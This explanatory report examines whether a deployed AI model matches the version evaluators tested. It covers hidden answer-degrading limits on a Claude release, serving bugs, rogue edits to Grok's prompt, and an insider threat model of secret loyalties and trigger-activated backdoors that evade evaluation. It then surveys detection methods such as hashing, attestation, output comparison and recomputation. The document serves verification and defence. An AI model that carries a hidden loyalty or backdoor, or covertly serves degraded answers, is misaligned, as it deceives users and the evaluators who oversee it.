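Claude Fable 5 does not answer every request sent to it. Classifiers check requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request automatically goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and the user gets a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal with a reason unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

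These rules affected outside tests soon after the release. In every independent evaluation described in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator who collected only the answers could have mistaken Opus 4.8's for Fable 5's and reported a score that mixed the two models' results.

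Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A developer that stores the questions could train later models on them, which would make the test useless. An evaluator may have to choose between testing the served model thoroughly and keeping its test usable for later models.

For the first days after the launch, Fable 5 had another set of limits that users could not see. They applied to requests about developing frontier language models, for example designing the systems on which such models train. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording of the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, using methods such as these:

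- changing the prompt;
- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model by training a small number of weights.

With the last method, some users could have received answers from weights that differed slightly from everyone else's, under the same model name. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). If the affected requests were spread at random, an evaluator who sent 1,000 requests would have had about a one in four chance of seeing an affected answer. They would then have had to recognise that a plausible answer was worse than it should have been. An evaluator who asked about building language models would have hit the limits much more often, but would first have needed a reason to suspect that the limits existed.

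Anthropic described the limits in the system card. It argued that it was enforcing its existing terms and did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break them. Critics replied that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Within two days, the company reversed the hidden part of the policy, apologised and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted from WIRED in Willison, 2026). Flagged requests of this kind now also go to an Opus model, with a notice.

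The critics had a good case, especially from an evaluator's point of view. Visible refusals lower a score, but the evaluator can report how often the model refused. Hidden limits would have lowered the score without explanation, and researchers who relied on Fable 5 in their experiments could have drawn the wrong conclusions from its poor output.

### Faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

Users of Claude 3 complained in April 2024 that the model had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changed, that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded it from "a frozen pristine copy", and that the company saw nowhere that drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may have been correct at the time, but events the following year showed that a model's answers can change even when its file does not.

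In August and early September 2025, users again reported that Claude was giving poor answers, and this time they were right. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the model (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

The first began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much worse. At the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

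On 25 August, a misconfiguration caused some servers to generate text incorrectly. Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in the middle of English answers, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was harder to find. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the server picks from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, one part of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could produce different results for which token was most likely. Sometimes the server left that token out of the options. Anthropic had introduced a workaround for a related fault in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most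 likely tokens. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

None of these bugs altered the stored weights. Anthropic had what it called strict equivalence standards for the three types of hardware it runs Claude on, but its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report from the time, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

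An outside evaluator's chances of noticing the bugs would have depended on which service they used to reach the model. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of requests for Sonnet 4 on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect either service. Someone testing Claude through Google's service could have correctly reported that it was working normally during the same hour that one request in six was going wrong elsewhere.

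InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the company's account of the bugs contradicts this. Anthropic later developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Those tests should catch a fault that degrades answers in general, but they could still miss a change that affects only a few chosen requests.

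### A programming tool that got worse in 2026

A similar series of complaints in spring 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes to the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, so an evaluator testing the model through it would have found nothing wrong, while programmers using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results.

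Two of the changes were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It told users in the program, and changed the default back on 7 April after they complained. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. On one test in a broader set run later, the instruction lowered the scores of two versions of Claude Opus by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days after adding it.

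The third was a bug in a change that Anthropic introduced on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after an hour's break. The change was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

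This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of their sessions. An unrelated internal experiment complicated the search further. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

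Anthropic had strong reasons to find these faults and had access to the source code, servers and weights, but it still needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug. Outside evaluators have none of that access and could hardly be expected to do better. Testing Claude Code itself as well as the API would at least have given them a chance of seeing the decline.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

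On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. In a statement the next day, reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and violated company policies.

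xAI's statement also acknowledged that whoever changed the prompt had bypassed the usual review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The company did not name the person responsible, and outsiders have only its account of what happened.

It was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

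Both changes were clumsy. The one in May made Grok raise the same subject repeatedly, so users noticed at once. An instruction that slightly favoured one side of a political question, or applied only when certain people asked, could have lasted much longer. No evaluation before release would have caught the change, because the person made it afterwards and did not need to alter the weights.

In response, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publication lets outsiders review the prompts and comment on changes. They still have to trust that Grok uses the published prompts, much as people who read the XZ repository trusted that the archive matched it. The monitoring team is more likely than outside reviewers to catch someone who edits the prompt in use without changing the published one.

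Of these cases, the changes to Grok are the closest to deliberate tampering by an insider, and they affected only a prompt. None of the cases involved secretly replacing a model's weights. A careful replacement would be much harder for outsiders to notice than the changes to Grok were, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody had tried it.

### Why an insider might want a gap

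*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a strong motive for tampering with a model. They worry that a leader or small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One way would be to give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users or its government while advancing one person's interests. If armed forces or government departments came to rely on the system, that person could gain great influence over them. The system might also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

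An insider who wanted to deploy a model with a hidden loyalty would have to get it past the evaluators. They could train the loyalty into the weights before the tests and try to make it hard to detect, for example by having it appear only in rare situations. Or they could let evaluators examine a clean checkpoint and put altered weights on the servers afterwards. Even accurate and thorough tests would then miss the loyalty, because the evaluators would never have tested the altered weights.

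The second method is riskier for the insider because it creates a mismatch between two sets of weights, which a colleague might discover by comparing them. Training the loyalty in from the start creates no such mismatch. If evaluators are poor at finding hidden loyalties, the insider has little reason to take the extra risk. As their methods improve, the insider has more reason to keep the loyalty out of the weights they test. Better evaluations could therefore make it more important to know which weights the servers are running.

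An insider could swap the model for only some users, for example by sending one government department's requests to servers with altered weights while everyone else, including the evaluators, got the clean ones. Developers have legitimate reasons to make the tools this requires, and an insider who controlled those tools would have less to build. Anthropic already routes some requests to a different model, and its hidden limits on Fable 5 showed that a company could plan to alter the model itself for a small share of requests.

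Internal controls make this harder for most employees. OpenAI, for instance, encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened the rules on who may use them. But some people must be able to load the weights, and others decide who gets that access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are particularly concerned about the heads of AI companies and governments. The person at xAI got around a review, but these leaders might not need to. They could order the change and call it a product decision, and the staff who carried it out might have no reason to doubt them.

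## Checking that the served model is the evaluated one

Someone can check whether users get the model that evaluators tested by comparing the weight files, verifying evidence signed by the server's hardware, comparing the two models' answers, or repeating part of the computation. If the weights are secret, only comparing answers works without the developer's help, and it gives the weakest evidence.

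### Hashes and signatures of weight files

A large model usually consists of several weight files and some smaller ones, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An evaluator who has these files can hash each one when testing the model and keep a list of the hashes. Later, someone has to hash the files that the server actually loads and compare the results with the list. The table gives an invented example, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

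| File | Hash at evaluation | Hash on server A | Hash on server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | e90b |
| Weights, part 2 | 52fa | 52fa | 1d46 |
| Tokenizer | b83d | b83d | b83d |

Server A has the evaluated files. Server B has different weights, but the hashes don't show how different, because any change to a file gives a completely different hash. The developer may have trained the model further or only rounded each weight, for example from 0.7312 to 0.73. Developers routinely convert weights before serving them, so an evaluator should expect a mismatch even when nothing is wrong.

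The evaluator therefore also needs the hash of the converted file and a reason to believe this file came from the one they tested. If the conversion tool gives the same result every time, anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build. Testing the converted model itself would be simpler, if the developer has it ready in time.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign such a list of hashes. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program writes a manifest of all the model's files and their hashes, then signs the whole manifest, so replacing just the tokenizer would invalidate the signature. Signing doesn't change the model's own files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency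 with Sigstore*, the manifest and signature go into one separate file, so users don't have to keep track of two.

Signers can use their own key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, the person checking the signature has to name the identity they expect, as the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a public collection, deploys it, or uses it as input for another model. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way.

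Signing and checking the files takes little longer than reading them once. But a valid signature shows only that the key's holder approved the files, as Jia Tan's signatures did for the backdoored XZ archives. Signing is useful to people who download a model and run it themselves. Most outside evaluators never receive the files, so they would have to trust the developer to report the correct hashes for both the model they tested and the model on the servers.

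A developer that keeps a model's weights secret could still publish the hash of the evaluated checkpoint. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, and it commits the company to one version. Employees or government inspectors who later had access to the servers could check the files there against the hash.

### Evidence signed by the server's hardware

Attestation gives outsiders evidence, independent of the developer, of what a server has loaded. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of its firmware and system image, called measurements, and signs them with a key designed never to leave the hardware. The user's software checks that the signature comes from the manufacturer's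 hardware and that the measurements match those of an approved image.

The weights are usually too large to include in that image, so a program in the TEE loads them afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server program that computes the hash of the weights it loads and adds it to the signed evidence. The weights stay secret, but users can trust the hash because they can read the program that computed it, and the hardware has measured that program.

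Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a separate proposal despite the similar name, built a prototype that links an evaluation to the model that users reach. It works in three steps:

1. If the model needs converting, the developer sends it in encrypted form to a TEE. The TEE converts it and publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the result.
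2. For the evaluation, the developer loads the model into a fresh TEE and the auditor loads the test program and questions. Neither side sees the other's material. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, program and questions to the score.
3. The TEE that serves users compares the hash of the model it loads with the published one, and stops if they differ. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement that links the prompt and the answer to the model's hash and its score.

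The first step solves the problem of mismatched hashes, but it proves only that one file came from the other, and the two models may still behave differently. In the prototype, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a 16-bit version running on a graphics processor (GPU) scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to both precision and context size.

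The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a comparable machine without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary machine without a TEE.)

Newer GPUs have their own TEE support. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without the TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced total output by about 3% and raised the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. For a model that fits on one such GPU, the slowdown is no longer a strong objection. Larger models need several GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that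 the technology did not yet support this.

Some companies have put parts of this into practice. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI tasks that are too large for a user's own device. Schnabl and colleagues compare their published system image to Apple's, which outsiders can also rebuild and inspect. Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing publishes more of what an evaluator needs. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it runs a language model inside a TEE and provides a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. According to the same paper, Anthropic has published a technical approach that also protects prompts and outputs.

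These systems are mainly meant to keep weights and customers' data secret. They could also link the served model to an evaluation, but only if the evaluators recorded the measurements or version identifiers of what they tested. Otherwise users would learn that they had reached an approved model, but not whether anyone outside the company had examined it.

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware manufacturer. Apple makes the chips in its own servers, so its users must trust the same company either way. Researchers have also found attacks on several kinds of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting users choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation works only on particular GPUs, and not on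 Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This matters for Anthropic, which serves Claude partly on TPUs.

The evidence also covers only the software inside the TEE, so a filter or router outside it can still change which model answers a request or what the user sees. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it builds into the measured image.

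### Comparing answers through the public interface

An outside auditor can send the same prompts to the served model and to a trusted copy of the evaluated model, then compare the answers. Model outputs are partly random, so two sets of answers will differ even if they come from the same model. The auditor has to test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. They collected answers from a reference P, such as the weights that a developer has published, and from a commercial service Q. They then estimated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

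MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from P to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from Q, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the reference agree on average in 12 of 50 positions, and two answers from the service also agree in 12. If both run the same model, an answer from one should agree with an answer from the other in about 12 positions, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they agree in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more,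 the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Against models with reduced precision or hidden watermarks, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The test could detect training on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which is encouraging for an evaluator who can't guess what a developer has changed.

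They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by one provider) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. All were supposed to run one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those Meta's weights produced at both full and 16-bit precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The answers from its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

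The test did not identify the cause of any of the failures. A provider might have reduced the precision, applied a setting incorrectly or served a different model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers.

Cai and colleagues had less success. The text classifiers they trained did no better than guessing at telling four models' answers from those of the same models at 8-bit precision. Scores on standard benchmarks also barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at its original precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The MMD test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, it flagged the model about as often as it would have flagged an unaltered one.

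Gao and colleagues had found that their test was good at detecting 8-bit versions, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Cai and colleagues got clearer evidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each token, but many providers don't reveal these, and the auditor needs the reference weights to compute probabilities for comparison.

Newer tests use far fewer tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these "border inputs" it switches between two or more. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of them. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature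 approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit on a tied input and vanishes on any other.

Such inputs are easy to find. Chauvin and colleagues send random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer, which took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tried. Their method, which they tried on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only a model's answers. It compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones, so an evaluator could record border inputs during an evaluation and check them again after release. But new chips or software can also change the answers to these inputs, so a detected change would not necessarily mean new weights.

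*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how often it picks each option from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since these frequencies differ between models. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test usually told 16 models apart, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. An unchanged model could also fail the test if its system prompt or other settings changed, and Miao and colleagues state that they test a service's behaviour and not its weights.

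*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often another test raises such false alarms. The test flagged a different model in 78% of cases and a slight change of temperature in only 8%. But it also flagged a change between minimum and high reasoning effort on the same model in 61% of cases. Developers legitimately change that setting, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, so an evaluator would have to rule out such a change before suspecting new weights.

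All these tests need a reference that the auditor trusts. For a reseller, that can be the developer's own service, and for an open model, the published weights. If the developer's own service is in doubt, the only reference is the answers that evaluators saved during their tests. To make later checks possible, a developer could let evaluators save many answers to fixed prompts and record every setting. Even then, a pass would apply only to the prompts and accounts that the auditor used.

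### Repeating the computation

Someone who has the weights can check individual answers by running the model again, but the results will rarely be identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with the models set to choose the most likely token every time, and never got an exact match with their own copies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model, also set to choose the most likely token, produced 80 different answers.

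Much of this comes from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the two answers diverge from then on.

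The verifier therefore gives the evaluated model the prompt together with the provider's answer, rather than generating a new answer, and computes what the model would have output at each position. This takes one pass over the whole text, which is faster than generating it token by token. The verifier then needs a tolerance that accepts rounding differences but rejects a different model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, which are the least sensitive to rounding, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values and compares them with the provider's. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. At the usual 16-bit precision, an answer fails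 if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| The right model with an added system prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

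The method produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing the errors in their own experiments, so this result was partly guaranteed. They also expect small changes to the prompt or weights to be much harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the method's single set of limits does not reliably detect reduced precision. A fingerprint of this kind shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

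Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of tokens. A model samples tokens using a random number generator, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the provider's choice at each position. Each possible token gets a score that combines its likelihood under the model with a random number. The verifier subtracts the score of the provider's token from the score of the token the verifier would have chosen. The difference is zero when the two tokens are the same, which happened more than 98% of the time.

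To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on different GPUs and software and recorded how large the differences became. They then measured how well they could detect incorrect set-ups while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest ones. With about 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the correct one almost perfectly. Storing the model's intermediate results at 8 bits is a subtler change, which typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model, they could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest examples came from different types of GPU, though they could when provider and verifier used the same type. A second version of the method compares compressed internal activity, as TOPLOC does, and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

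Choosing which set-ups count as honest is partly a matter of judgement. For the same model, one popular software package gave results that differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest examples. Including it would have made the tolerance wide enough to hide a change they wanted to catch.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that verifiers may not need a tolerance for numerical differences. Two runs gave bit-identical results when they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of simultaneous requests. The only true randomness came from certain routines that handle compressed weights and add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of the matching conditions stay fixed while a server is running,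 so the only extra information the provider would have to record at each step is the number of simultaneous requests.

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a verifier would not need the same hardware. An earlier method got identical results by making the calculation independent of the number of simultaneous requests, but it reduced throughput by about 20%. When results are exactly reproducible, any mismatch means that the provider's record is wrong in some way, though finding the error would take more work. The experiments used open models and NVIDIA hardware, and the emulator's complete run was on a small model, Qwen3 4B.

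### How many requests to check

A verifier can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a fraction p of requests goes to a different model, the probability that none of n randomly chosen requests went to it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one did is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and the verifier checks 100 requests, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Share of requests that go to the other model | Checks for a 95% chance of including one | Checks for a 99% chance |
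|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 27 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 15,349 |

The top row corresponds to the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, and the bottom row to Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Even 10,000 checks would be a negligible share of a large service's traffic, so the number of checks is rarely the obstacle for someone who has the weights and the records.

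If the verifier recognises only a fraction d of the affected requests they check, p × d replaces p in the formula. When p is 1% and d is one half, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299 for a 95% chance of recognising at least one affected request.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 299 checks on an honest service have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm. The verifier would have to either look for more alarms than expected, which takes a larger sample, or recheck each flagged answer with a more precise method. Exact recomputation would avoid this problem.

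The formula also assumes that the checks are a random sample of the requests that matter. If only one government department's requests go to different weights, p is zero for an auditor who samples only the auditor's own requests, however many they check. Detecting the substitution would require sampling the department's traffic.

### Recomputing without revealing the weights

Few companies would hand their weights to an outside verifier, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that outsiders can't use their method on closed models. A developer can use the method to check its own servers, and doing so might have shortened Anthropic's search for its 2025 bugs. A trusted inspector could also run it on the developer's premises.

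Another option is to repeat part of the computation inside a TEE. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records its computation in blocks and a TEE recomputes a few of them. The chance of detecting a substituted model was 98.0% in one setting and 79.6% in another. For a model edited to insert a backdoor, the recomputed blocks differed from the record by several orders of magnitude more than rounding could explain. That result applies to blocks that contain the edit, so the TEE has to recompute one of those to detect the backdoor.

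*IMMACULATE* (2026) starts from a published hash of the model. With each answer, the provider returns a commitment (a kind of sealed record) to the numbers the model used to choose its tokens. After receiving the answers, the auditor picks requests at random and demands a proof for each one. Storing the necessary data takes about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

Song applies a similar idea to closed models with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden system prompt and rules for choosing tokens. It can then prove that an answer came from a computation consistent with that commitment. If evaluators received these proofs with their test answers, users could later check that the proofs for their own answers used the same commitment. Neither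 group would have to see the weights or trust a hardware manufacturer.

To save time, the proof covers only k randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If the wrong pieces account for a share σ of the compute, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (1 − σ)^k, the same formula as for checking requests. Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million other calculations from five models.

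The proofs are still slow to generate. One for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU, though an ordinary processor could verify it in about ten milliseconds. Song's default threshold for σ is one half, so the guarantee does not cover an answer if less than half of the computation behind it was wrong. That threshold is suitable for catching a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, but an evaluator worried about an insider altering a small part of the weights would want a much lower one. Reducing it to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so each proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

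## How far the comparison holds

In both cases, people review one version and use another, and whoever controls the step in between can change what users get without changing what reviewers saw. But XZ Utils was a volunteer project with two maintainers that distributed files, while an AI company runs its model as a service.

### Earlier uses of XZ Utils as a warning about AI

Discussions of AI that cite XZ Utils have mostly been about code rather than model weights. For example, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) uses the backdoor to argue that AI coding tools should build programs from modules that people have reviewed and certified. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* warns that AI could make similar attacks common in open-source projects.

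Work that applies the lessons of software security to AI models tends not to start from the XZ attack. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks, recommended digital signatures for public collections of models seven years before the attack. Google (2023) wrote that people can think of training as a "build", which turns inputs into a finished product as a compiler does.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the attack on the software company SolarWinds as its main example. Attackers inserted a backdoor while the company's software was being built, so the source repository stayed clean. The company signed the result with its own certificate, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In one respect this case is closer to AI model release than XZ Utils is, because SolarWinds, like most AI developers, sold a product whose source customers couldn't inspect.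 XZ Utils remains the better precedent for a backdoor planted by an insider who was authorized to make and sign the release.

Two works describe the gap in AI release. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn of "model swap attacks", in which someone replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned model trained separately. They think signed checkpoints and checksums (hashes) of the weights are the most promising defence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that a claim signed at the end of training differs from the same claim signed at publication, because a malicious insider could have tampered with the model in between. It recommends signing at both points.

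The part-by-part matching below is an inference from the facts of the two cases and shouldn't be credited to any of these authors.

| XZ Utils | AI model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Evaluated checkpoint | Close in purpose, since reviewers judge the release by it. Loose otherwise, because the repository is public and readable and records every change |
| Release archive | Served model | Close in purpose, since this is what people use. Loose in form, because one is a file and the other a running service |
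| Generated files | Converted weights | Close. A legitimate step makes the two objects differ, so a difference alone arouses no suspicion |
| Jia Tan, who built and signed the archives | Staff who put models on the servers | Fairly close. Both act after the review, but a company knows who its staff are and usually divides the work among them |
| Packager at a distribution | Customer who builds a product on the model | Loose. Both pass the result on to other people, but only the packager receives files to inspect |

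People can also check a converted model much as they would a generated file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites Liu and Tsai's test of whether converted models on Hugging Face, a public collection, can be reproduced bit for bit from the publishers' full-precision files. Collin did the equivalent when he regenerated the translation files in Jia Tan's archives.

### A closer counterpart to the trigger

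Replacing a model's weights is a cruder attack than the one on XZ Utils. Jia Tan put most of the backdoor in the public repository and left out just the part that activated it, which was only in the release archives.

An AI model could have the same split. Suppose an insider trains a backdoor into the weights that evaluators receive, and the backdoor stays inactive until a certain phrase appears. The insider later adds the phrase to the system prompt on the servers. Banerjee and Aarne mention this possibility in a footnote, and Tom Davidson describes something similar in a January 2026 research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. The weights on the servers would have the same hash as the evaluated ones. Evaluators who never used the phrase would have seen a normal model, much as readers of the XZ repository saw a damaged test file.

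*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how a distributor could alter a downloadable model's behaviour without changing its weights, by replacing the template that formats its conversations, which is stored in the same file. Comparing only the weights would miss this change, so a useful comparison has to cover everything the server loads, including the system prompt.

### Private weights and a service that keeps changing

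Anyone could download the repository and the release archive of XZ Utils 5.6.1 and compare them without asking the project. For most leading AI models, only some of the developer's staff can access both sets of weights. An outsider who suspects a swap has to ask the company to investigate, and someone senior there may be responsible for the swap.

Models with published weights are an exception. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell note that these models allow more open research and testing, but that people can also modify them however they like. Someone who downloads such a model can compare its hash with the original publisher's, if they know who that publisher was.

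This difference matters a little less than it seems, because hardly anyone compared the XZ Utils archive with the repository, though both were public for almost three weeks. The altered macro file was discovered only after Freund had traced a slow login. An AI company that automatically checked a model's hash every time a server loaded it would be doing more verification than the public did for XZ Utils.

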